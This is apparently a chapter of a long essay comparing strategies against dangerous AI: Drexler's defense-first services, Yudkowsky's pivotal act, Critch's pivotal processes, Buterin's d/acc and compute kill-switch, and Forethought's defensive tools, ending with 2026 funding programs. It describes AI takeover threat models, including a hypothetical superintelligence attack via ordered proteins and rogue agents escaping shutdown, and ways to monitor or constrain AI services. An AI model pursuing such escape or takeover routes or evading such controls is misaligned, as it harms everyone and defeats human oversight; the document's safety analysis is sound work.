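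These limits would mostly protect the leader's own citizens. Foreigners cannot vote in the leader's elections, and a later legislature can repeal a law. Other countries would be safer if the leader helped them resist its own power. Ronald Reagan offered to share his missile shield with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the United States would not even sell the Soviets dairy equipment. North could make a more convincing offer by publishing its interceptor designs and letting South's factories build the interceptors on the same schedule as its own. It could start with technology that only prevents accidents. Trager recounts that the United States developed locks to prevent the unauthorized arming of nuclear weapons and shared the technology with the Soviet Union.

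Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the state spread power among its citizens by giving each one a cryptographic key to a portion of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could activate the portion or lease it to others. The proposal is intended to replace the leverage that workers lose when machines can do their jobs, but it would also obstruct a coup, since the plotters would need millions of people to lend them their keys. It would work only if the chips themselves could not run without the keys, because soldiers loyal to the plotters could occupy the data centers.

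The eventual leader is most likely to accept such limits before it knows it will lead. Suppose two rivals, North and South, each value dominating the other at 20 points more than equality, and being dominated at 100 points less. If each has an even chance of winning, the race is worth 40 points less than equality to both, so both should want rules that restrain the winner. If North becomes 90 percent sure of winning, the race is worth 8 points more than equality to North, and it will no longer want the rules.

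## World stabilization compared with the pivotal act

A leader that is far enough ahead could use its AI to stop rivals from building dangerous AI, without needing them to agree to any rules. Writers on AI safety call this a pivotal act. The idea comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky and Drexler both expect that somebody will eventually build a hostile superintelligence unless others prevent it. Drexler would prepare the world to survive one, while a pivotal act would stop anyone from building one.

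### What counts as pivotal

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a website that explains Yudkowsky's approach to AI alignment, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. In practice, researchers use it for a good event that secures a win for humanity or makes one much more likely. The entry keeps the definition narrow because otherwise people could call almost any useful work pivotal. For example, someone studying truck drivers who lose their jobs to robots could argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries start AI arms races.

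Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences. Dealing continues until a red ace wins the game, a black ace loses it, or some other card stops it. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 percent to 90 percent would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 percent to 51 percent would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Arbital also lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture, among the achievements that would leave the game unchanged.

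Arbital argues that companies may well build voice assistants because customers want them, but that this doesn't prevent anyone from building a superintelligence later. The same is true of translation services. This is a fair warning to anyone who takes comfort in the services model. Drexler's defenses, by contrast, would let the world survive the first rogue superintelligence, though they would neither stop people from building superintelligences nor make beneficial ones more likely.

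### Yudkowsky's argument

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) is a long list of reasons to expect disaster. The part about pivotal acts amounts to this:

1. An unaligned AI above a certain level of ability would kill everyone, so its builders could not learn from their mistake and try again.
2. Several groups will soon be able to build such an AI.
3. Persuasion will not stop them all.
4. Therefore, while only one or a few groups have a powerful AI, someone must use it to stop the rest.
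5. No AI weak enough to be safe is strong enough to do this.
6. Therefore, someone must align a dangerously powerful AI, and must succeed on the first critical try.

To support the first premise, Yudkowsky describes an attack that he considers a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. The superintelligence emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds microscopic machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. A Lawfare article about a later book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, objects that the risk of extinction remains unproven and depends on open questions. Drexler could accept the premise for an unprepared world but deny it for a prepared one. The DNA screening in his pandemic example would block the first step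 of this attack, though Yudkowsky would expect a superintelligence to find another way.

The second premise has held up well. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the first group became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average, so the gap may be shorter than two years. The third premise follows partly from the second. If the largest developers all hold back, smaller ones will eventually catch up, unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.

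The fifth premise is that there are "no pivotal weak acts". Yudkowsky argues that people cannot stop every dangerous project now because they face opponents of roughly equal ability. They would need an AI that can do things they could not have worked out, and such an AI would be too capable for weakness to keep it safe. Its developers also could not train it by letting it fail a thousand times at the real task.

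Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. The AI would have to design microscopic machines that find and destroy chips all over the world and prevent anyone from making more. Yudkowsky does not propose doing this, and he says that an AI capable of it would be needlessly difficult to align. He offers the example as a slight overestimate of the power that a real pivotal act would require. He chose one that he could disown because every real candidate he knows of is too shocking for polite discussion. The example is useful for testing whether a method for making AI safe would still work on an AI that could do something this hard.

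Drexler's best reply is to the fifth premise, that an unaligned AI can be safe only if it is weak. He wants services that are strong but bounded, and thousands of them could together do work that no weak AI could. One of Yudkowsky's two answers is that abilities generalize. Just as an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, a service that designs interceptors could design attack drones. Drexler can accept this, since his red team designs attacks on purpose, and still deny that a service with this ability would therefore want to use it.

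Yudkowsky's other answer is that a system much smarter than its users may be dangerous even if they only read what it writes. Drexler's precautions, such as separating the services and resetting them between tasks, address this danger, but only for as long as people keep them up. Yudkowsky compares a powerful AI to a nuclear core that would melt down without constant attention to its design. The comparison seems to fit Drexler's services too, because a panel of SI-level advisers, unlike a map program, is unsafe when people use it carelessly.

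### Critch's two replies

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that the world should not let unsafe projects continue. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022), he objects to AI companies planning to shut down everyone else's projects by force. Such a company would have to hire people willing to hack, sabotage or threaten its competitors. These employees would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders, and would start to distrust one another as the team grew. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

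The plan would do harm even if the company never carried it out. Competitors would hear of it from former employees, fear for their property and their safety, and race harder to finish first. The company would therefore want to keep its plan secret, which would make other companies' secrets look more sinister as well. Critch adds in a second essay that the chief executive should also be nervous, because an employee willing to break into other companies for the greater good might steal a copy of their own company's AI.

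Critch also sees a gap in the argument for pivotal acts, because even if someone must stop the unsafe projects, it doesn't have to be the company with the best AI. The company could show its most alarming results to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate the technology. Critch wants humanity to develop devices that can destroy computer hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan them. One reader objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Others pointed out that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though everybody understands the danger of a plague.

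The second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), distinguishes a result from the way people reach it. A pivotal outcome is a large change that puts humanity on a safer path. In a pivotal process, many institutions reach that outcome through many steps, none of which changes the whole world at once. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent, and 20 separate measures each remove a tenth of the risk that remains. Together they lower the chance to about 6 percent, but someone looking only for pivotal acts might reject all 20 because none lowers it by more than five percentage points.

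### The dispute over an AI immune system

Critch's example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices is ready to use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that seem to be running rogue AI agents. Different companies and states could design, build and install the devices.

Yudkowsky replied by asking what "way more secure" meant, who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such proposals are, and that a vague proposal only sounds less frightening.

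He asked about Rowhammer, an attack that rapidly accesses some memory cells to change the data in neighboring ones. It could break software proved correct, because it violates the proof's assumptions about the hardware. A reader who works on such systems answered that the attacker generally has to run code on the target and know its exact hardware and software. Three separate computers that vote on every result would defeat the attack. This is reassuring for a small machine with a fixed job, such as an interceptor's controller. A machine that looks for rogue agents is harder to protect, because it has to examine whatever data they send and needs regular updates as the agents change.

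False alarms are another problem. If the network watched 100,000 data centers and had a one-in-a-million chance each day of wrongly flagging each one, it would attack a harmless data center about every ten days. People could check each alarm first, but that would give a rogue agent more time. The same reader suspected that the devices would in practice be missiles with small warheads, and asked whether one based in the United States would be fired at a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia.

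Critch had said that the example needed more detail and that he wanted to discuss only how people might bring it about. That is reasonable, but Yudkowsky's questions still need answers. Dividing the construction among many institutions makes the network less alarming to build, but whoever controls the finished network can still destroy anyone's computers.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, was willing to choose a process over a single act if the process turned out to be the most likely to succeed. He objected to ruling out single acts in advance or treating people who discuss them as villains. He argued that adding steps and institutions gives a plan more places to fail and makes its flaws harder to see. It also takes time, and he already expected careful AI projects to be slower than careless ones.

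Bensinger distinguished a plan that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked tests that might have been faulty. This prevented some harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing caused much more harm. Similarly, a cautious process might harm nobody and still finish too late to prevent a disaster.

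His own example of a pivotal act is gentler than burning GPUs. An AI would help build fast, accurate emulations of human brains, and thousands of copies of the best thinkers would then watch the world's AI projects and intervene locally when one became dangerous. This is fairly close to Drexler's surveillance and security services, but with emulated people doing the work. But the emulations might be persons with rights of their own, and a few thousand very fast thinkers who agreed with one another could become too powerful for anyone else to check.

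### An agent in charge of the world

Drexler's 2019 report gives three objections to the idea that an AI agent should take control of the world and run it according to human values. Nobody can define human values in a way that people would generally accept. Nobody can build a system that people would trust to optimize the world. And an agent that tried to take control, openly or secretly, would probably provoke powerful actors to attack it first.

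The first two objections do not apply to Yudkowsky's version, in which the AI does one enormous task and does not have to govern anything. He also requires much less than perfect values. He writes that he would accept an AI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

The third objection does apply. Governments would treat anyone who destroyed their chips as an enemy, and rivals who suspected the plan might sabotage it beforehand, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The builders would have to defend themselves against armies and stop every country from rebuilding its chip factories, perhaps for decades. They would then be governing the world in important respects, so Drexler's first two objections would also apply.

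Here is how the two strategies compare:

| | Defense first | Pivotal act |
|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | States, companies and the owners of computers | The group with the first AI that is powerful enough |
| **How quickly** | Over years, before a dangerous agent exists | Within months, before competitors catch up |
| **With whose consent** | Most of the people who install the defenses or admit inspectors | Nobody's outside the group |
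| **What the AI must be trusted to do** | Many bounded jobs that people and other systems can check | One vast task in the open world, correctly the first time |
| **After partial failure** | The finished parts may still help, and people can repair the rest | Rivals are hostile and may still have enough chips |

The pivotal act's great advantage is speed. Interceptors that take a year to install are useless against a dangerous agent that is six months away. The act's weakness is that it might only partly succeed. The world has about 20 million advanced AI chips, so destroying 99 percent of them would leave 200,000, enough for two training runs of 100,000 chips each. The owners of the remaining chips would have good reason to use them quickly and in secret.

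An incomplete defense can also do harm. Repairing the software on half the world's computers protects that half, but a partial missile shield can be worse than none because it is most useful to a country that strikes first.

### Is defense first a pivotal act under another name?

If Drexler's defenses worked, they would be a pivotal outcome by almost any definition. That alone is not an objection, but the worry is that someone would have to impose them. If the world can survive a few rogue agents, defenders can leave some unwilling countries alone. If it cannot survive even one, the services must stop every dangerous project on Earth, and someone must be able to overrule every government that shelters such a project.

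Patching the world's software is the easiest case. If AI services write the patches and owners choose to install them, nobody is forced to do anything. But many owners will not install them, and a company might be tempted to release a program that spreads by itself and patches every computer it reaches. That single act could fix almost the same set of computers as voluntary patching, but without the owners' consent.

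Asking for owners' consent also limits the damage from a faulty repair. Suppose a repair goes to 100 million computers and breaks one in 10,000. If it reaches them all at once, 10,000 fail, some of them perhaps in hospitals. If one percent of owners install it first, about 100 fail, and the other owners can wait for a better version. Yudkowsky would probably say that neither approach is pivotal, because the attack he imagines needs only an email account and a willing helper.

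Seizing an illegal data center requires force, but that doesn't necessarily make it a pivotal act. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) calls for a treaty that would gather the specialized chips for large AI systems into a limited number of data centers under international supervision. People could predict when force would be used to uphold the treaty and avoid it by obeying the law. A vigilante who attacked one data center would accomplish nothing, since other companies would buy the next chips. Yudkowsky argues that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 percent of humanity.

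Police who seize a data center with a warrant can return the chips if they were wrong, and AI only has to help them find the building. Yudkowsky denies that this kind of enforcement requires a worldwide tyranny. The nuclear powers slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world dictatorship, which some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought was the only way to keep every country from getting them. Defense first could use such enforcement without becoming a pivotal act, provided that the government where the data center is located accepts the law.

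The hardest case is a rival state that builds an unmonitored data center. Yudkowsky's example is North Korea doing this with stolen chips. He would have the other powers warn it, then destroy the data center with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed, even though North Korea has nuclear bombs. He wants the warning to be blunt because countries have started wars by misreading polite ones.

Strong defenses could make such a strike unnecessary, but they would have to be very strong. Suppose the strike would certainly end the project but carries a 2 percent chance of nuclear war. Left alone, the project has a 10 percent chance of releasing an agent that would kill everyone in an unprepared world. Let d be the chance that the defenses stop this agent, and count extinction as ten times as bad as the war:

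expected harm of the strike = 0.02 × 1 = 0.02

expected harm of waiting = 0.10 × (1 − d) × 10 = 1 − d

Waiting is better only if d is above 98 percent. The figures are invented, and a nuclear war might be much more than a tenth as bad as extinction. But if their defenses were weak, Drexler's defenders would face the same choice as Yudkowsky's treaty powers.

If the rival is a great power such as the United States or China, no coalition could enforce the law against it the way police enforce it against a company. Disabling its project by force would effectively be a pivotal act, or an attempt at one, even if AI services planned it and elected leaders approved it.

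### What each side would have to concede

Drexler would have to concede that excellent services don't protect anyone just by existing, and that putting defense first avoids coercion only if the defenses can withstand agents let loose by an unwilling state. If they can't, his preference for consent doesn't settle what to do. He would also have to treat strong services as systems that need constant safeguards, which makes them more like Yudkowsky's powerful AI than the word "service" suggests.

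Yudkowsky would have to concede that his claim about weak acts does not rule out using many strong, bounded systems over several years. His treaty is also hard to reconcile with his 2022 argument in *AGI Ruin*, because it is a pivotal process in Critch's sense and depends on governments doing what he then had little hope they would do. If governments could enforce a halt, they would also have time to build defenses. Critch would have to say who controls the finished immune system and what its owners may do to a country that refuses to join.

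Yudkowsky's treaty would be hard to combine with Drexler's defenses, because a halt to AI progress would also stop the development of the SI-level services that Drexler wants. A halt could still leave the models that exist in 2026 available. These models already find software flaws much faster than people repair them, so defenders could spend the first years of a halt installing repairs.

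## Later programs: d/acc and AI-enabled defense

Defenders can start building before they have a treaty or SI-level services. In 2002 Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He argued that if a technology is profitable and needs no rare materials or large factories, someone will probably get around a ban on it, and for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people may still be able to choose which technologies arrive first.

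Bostrom's main example was nanotechnology, Drexler's field. Bostrom's paper cites Drexler, and Drexler's 2019 report uses Bostrom's term. Bostrom wanted defenses in place before many independent powers had nanotechnological weapons. He also wanted superintelligence early, because it could shorten the dangerous period between the weapons and the defenses against them. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, and the same objection applies to Drexler's AI services.

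### Four kinds of defense

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, brought the idea to a wider audience in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He was responding partly to "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement to speed up technology in general. Buterin's alternative, d/acc, would speed up technologies that favor defense. The "d" also stands for decentralization, democracy and "differential", and he credits the principle to the literature on differential technology development.

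He recommends an "Open Agency Architecture", which would split an AI system's planning, acting and perceiving into separate components, with human feedback between them. This closely resembles the "open agencies" that Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, prefers to opaque, unitary agents. But he doesn't mention Drexler, and the resemblance does not establish that d/acc was influenced by the 2019 report.

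Buterin divides defense into four kinds:

| Kind | What it protects against | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Attacks and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, local power and food |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, rapid tests, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Attacks where reasonable people agree who the attacker is | Hardened operating systems, security chips in phones |
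| Information | Deception where they may not agree | Community Notes, prediction markets |

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, attaches corrections to posts when people from across the political spectrum approve them. Drexler's interceptors and sensors most obviously lack this kind of defense, since interceptors were no obstacle to the agent that paid for two council candidates' campaigns.

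Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), describes a hypothetical pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers detect the new virus within a day or so of its sequencing. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they are infected. These precautions, along with air filters in most buildings, end the outbreak in two months without any mandates. Even if that 60 percent infected nobody, masks and isolation alone could stop a virus only if each infected person would otherwise infect fewer than 2.5 others. For a virus that would normally spread to six, the filters would have to cut that number to below 2.5, a reduction of more than 58 percent.

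### A defender that nobody has to trust

Drexler leaves open who would own the defenses and what rules they would enforce. Buterin starts from those questions. He thinks freedom survives best where defense is easy. Switzerland, for example, has very little central power, and its mountains have helped it stay independent. Where defense is hard, he expects people to end up under whoever is strongest, or under a protector who never leaves.

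Buterin also argues that a central defender is often the source of the danger. His example is COVID-19, which may have come from government-funded research and which the World Health Organization was slow to recognize as airborne. In nine social media polls, he asked whether people would rather let one group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it for everyone by ten years. A majority chose delay every time, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that people who follow the creator of Ethereum tend to distrust central institutions, which makes the polls weak evidence of public opinion.

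Decentralization raises the cost of some defenses. In the earlier model of a thousand cities, one group of interceptors could serve 50 cities, so 20 groups were enough. If no city trusts its neighbors to run a shared group, each must buy its own, and the total cost rises fiftyfold. Respirators and software repairs are cheaper to decentralize because each one protects its owner regardless of the neighbors.

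Buterin also doesn't count on the head start that Drexler's plan depends on. He welcomes AI's help with defense, but most of his defenses are things that people can build now. He doubts that they will be enough in the end, because he thinks someone will eventually build a superintelligence that thinks a thousand times faster than humans, and that no group of people "using tools with their hands" will be able to hold its own against it.

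Buterin's long-term answer is for humans to merge with AI, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps later by uploading their minds. Drexler could reply that the city's interceptors can fire without waiting for a person, because people set the rules in advance. That seems more practical for a city that has to be ready within a few years. Brain-computer interfaces would also give an agent skilled at hacking something new to attack, and Buterin admits that they are dangerous because they can write to people's minds as well as read them.

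A second disagreement is harder for Drexler to answer. His plan relies on many AI services that can check one another and together outmatch a single agent, but Buterin doubts that such a balance would last. Ethereum's developers tried to prevent any one program from running most of the network, and the leading program's share fell from over 70 percent to under 45 percent only because of deliberate effort. Among AI systems that improve themselves, the strongest might pull ahead before anyone could restore the balance. Nielsen agrees, noting that information industries often have one big winner. The defenders would therefore have to pay for variety among their services as well as for interceptors.

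### A switch for the world's AI chips

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that if superintelligence is six years away, developing air filters faster is not enough, and someone also has to slow down the dangerous work. *d/acc: one year later* offers two ways to do so.

The milder one is legal liability. Buterin would extend it beyond the users and developers of AI to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. This targets the weakest point in software defense, owners who leave known flaws unrepaired for weeks. Suppose a repair costs a water company $50,000, and without it there is a 1 percent chance that an AI will hijack the pumps and do $10 million of damage. The expected liability is $100,000, so the repair is worth buying. But if the company is worth only $2 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $20,000 and it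 does better to take the risk. Compulsory insurance could help, but no court will be able to collect damages after a successful AI takeover.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware, but not consumer computers, would contain a chip that lets the hardware run only if it receives three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for every device or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. Buterin prefers this approach to a race in which one country gains a lead and then limits the others, because the approach would restrain everyone equally.

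A year's pause would be long enough to install the city's interceptors, but it would also switch off most of the services that look for software flaws and read battery records, just when the defenders needed them. Exempting them would break the pause's all-or-nothing design, so the city would have to prepare smaller versions beforehand and keep them running on ordinary computers.

The switch could also go off by accident, since any of the three bodies can stop everything by failing to sign. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistaken failure every week, then:

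chance of an accidental pause in a year = 1 − 0.999^(3 × 52) ≈ 14%

A grace period of a few weeks would reduce this but would slow the response to a real emergency. Nobody has built a prototype that needs several countries' signatures, and the chips already in use would have to be replaced or refitted. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

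### Vaccines, markets and second chances

Defensive technologies are harder to tell from offensive ones than the name d/acc suggests. Nielsen observes that a country can use even a vaccine offensively, by withholding it from an enemy. He has met well-informed people who think brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive and others who think they are obviously offensive. Buterin replies that "freedom" and "equality" have unclear edges too, and people still find them useful. This is a fair defense of the principle, but it isn't enough for someone deciding whether to fund a missile shield. Nielsen advises having independent people re-examine such judgments regularly, which makes sense because a shield that is alarming with 300 interceptors can be reassuring with 4,000.

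Markets also tend to underpay for defense. A company that cleans the air in a railway station protects thousands of people who never pay it. Nielsen thinks the makers of COVID-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He asks how d/acc would change the market, a question Buterin's first essay does not clearly answer.

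Buterin's work on funding public goods is a partial answer. Under quadratic funding, which he helped to develop, a sponsor tops up small donations so that a project receives, before any scaling to fit the sponsor's budget:

total = (√first gift + √second gift + …)²

A hundred gifts of $1 produce $10,000, while one gift of $100 produces only $100, so projects with more supporters get more money. But donors support what they can see. They might choose interceptors on the roof of city hall and overlook the program that reconciles battery records. In Buterin's newer method, deep funding, jurors answer smaller questions, such as which of two pieces of software contributed more to a third. AI models then fill in the comparisons that the jurors had no time to make, and the method gives the most weight to the models that best match the jurors' answers. This is a promising way to divide a defense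 budget, though someone still has to provide the money.

Another worry is that d/acc depends on its followers' values. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that followers would have to keep building only approved technologies, and honoring others who do the same, long after the founders are dead, even as incentives pull the culture away from those values. Liability is a better safeguard than enthusiasm because it gives even people who have never heard of d/acc a reason to buy defenses.

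The most serious objection is that defenders may not get a second chance. Buterin is optimistic partly because people have solved earlier problems, such as London's smog and the hole in the ozone layer. He thinks that when one generation of technology causes a problem, the next can often fix it if people work at it. But people had generations to clean up the smog, and they would not have that long to develop a fix if an agent took over the world. Nielsen raises the related possibility of "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilization and are trivially easy to make once anyone knows how. He thinks that if they exist, the only sensible policy is never to discover them, and d/acc has no method for that.

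Decentralized defenders may also be slow, because nobody can order them all to act at once. For short timelines, Buterin proposes the weekly signature, which would give three international bodies power over most of the world's AI, so d/acc would then need something like the central authority it was meant to avoid.

### Speeding up useful AI

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the Oxford research organization Forethought, is closer to Drexler's proposal. It recommends speeding up particular uses of AI that would help humanity survive, including better forecasting, automated negotiation, treaty verification, and AI research on AI safety. Developers could build the necessary training data early, give these uses a larger share of computing power, and prepare institutions to adopt them.

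This proposal's connection to Drexler is documented. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) thank him for comments or conversations that led to the work. In *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, Cotton-Barratt says he has been reading Drexler for more than a decade. In a podcast about the proposal, Vaintrob mentions Drexler's writing when she describes an AI intermediary that could judge a secret and then provably forget it. She considers the proposal similar in spirit to d/acc, but limited to AI and more concerned with the worst risks. It also has no particular commitment to decentralization.

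The case for speeding up defensive AI tools rests on small differences in timing. Suppose an AI that can design a new kind of attack will arrive in June, and one that can design the defense will arrive in September. Speeding up the defensive AI by four months would bring it to May, before the attack AI. Forethought expects the market to develop the most profitable tools almost as fast as possible, so extra effort might speed those up by only weeks, but it might speed up tools with few paying customers by many months or even years. It suggests that about 30 percent of people who work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future, should already focus on this work.

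Speeding up one use of AI might speed up AI progress in general, which was the problem in the city's timetable. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt answer that a negotiation tool probably has little effect on that progress. They accept that automating research in one field could spill over into others, and would count that as a drawback. They still prefer speeding up good tools to slowing down bad ones, because anyone can start building a good tool, while a developer who holds back may be replaced by another.

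So far Forethought has mainly produced designs. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes tools that would let anyone get an expert-level forecast as easily as a web search, which could help a red team imagine attacks. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* ranks six tools roughly by how achievable they are now, with confidential monitoring and verification last. North and South would need that tool for their sealed inspector. The article also warns that confidential coordination could help people fix prices or plan a coup.

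### Where the money is going

The largest sum comes from OpenAI, which committed $1 billion on September 3, 2026, to help the people who protect essential services. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, the commitment covers subsidized access to its Daybreak security models and products, training, technical support and partnerships. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that operators in the United States will come first.

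A billion dollars in subsidized access is worth less to defenders than a billion in cash, because the scarcest resource in software defense is people to check and install repairs. Project Glasswing also gave defenders early access to a strong model, but repairs lagged far behind the discovery of flaws. If 50,000 hospitals and utilities split the billion equally, each would get $20,000, which would not pay a technician for a year. The training and technical support may therefore do more good than the models. The useful measure of success will be how many flaws these organizations fix, and how quickly.

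OpenAI also has a biological program. In May 2026, its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offered a specialized model, GPT-Rosalind, to vetted developers and US government partners, and described the aim as "defensive acceleration". The OpenAI Foundation has made "AI resilience" one of its first three priorities. On a smaller scale, Buterin's fund Balvi, which began with an accidental windfall of cryptocurrency, has paid for air filtering, far-UVC research and vaccine work, on condition that the results are open source. A program for founders of defensive startups, which 80,000 Hours advertised with an interview of Buterin, is called "def/acc".

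Governments have spent less on such programs but have some of the clearest results. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, for example, AI systems repaired software without human help. ARIA's projects on software proofs are still at the testing stage.

Here is how this work compares with the four measures in Drexler's 2019 report:

| Drexler's measure | Nearest work in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
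| A design contest between attackers and defenders | DARPA's final, the UK institute's simulated networks | Physical and biological attacks, and defenders who fight back |
| Building the defenses early | Glasswing, Daybreak, Rosalind, Balvi's air filters | Installation in most of the places that need it |
| Counting what untrusted groups could build | DNA screening, research on tracing AI chips | Inspectors with a legal right to count |
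| Acting on the count, with force in reserve | Companies that shut down their own agents | Anyone responsible for an agent that has escaped |

Most of the money goes to the second measure. Parts of the first exist, and a full contest would cost far less than the defenses themselves because it takes place mostly in simulation. Nobody is carrying out the third and fourth as Drexler described them. No inspectorate adds up batteries, chips and DNA machines to estimate the worst attack that an unknown group could mount, so nobody could say whether the city needs 2,500 interceptors or 25,000. When RAND ran its exercises, the United States still lacked a detailed plan for shutting down a rogue agent's machines.

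Nielsen's point about markets would predict this pattern. OpenAI can subsidize a product that it also sells, and a foundation can buy air filters without permission. But neither can force a battery factory to hand over its sales records or shut down someone else's data center. Only governments can grant those powers, and d/acc gives them little encouragement to do so.
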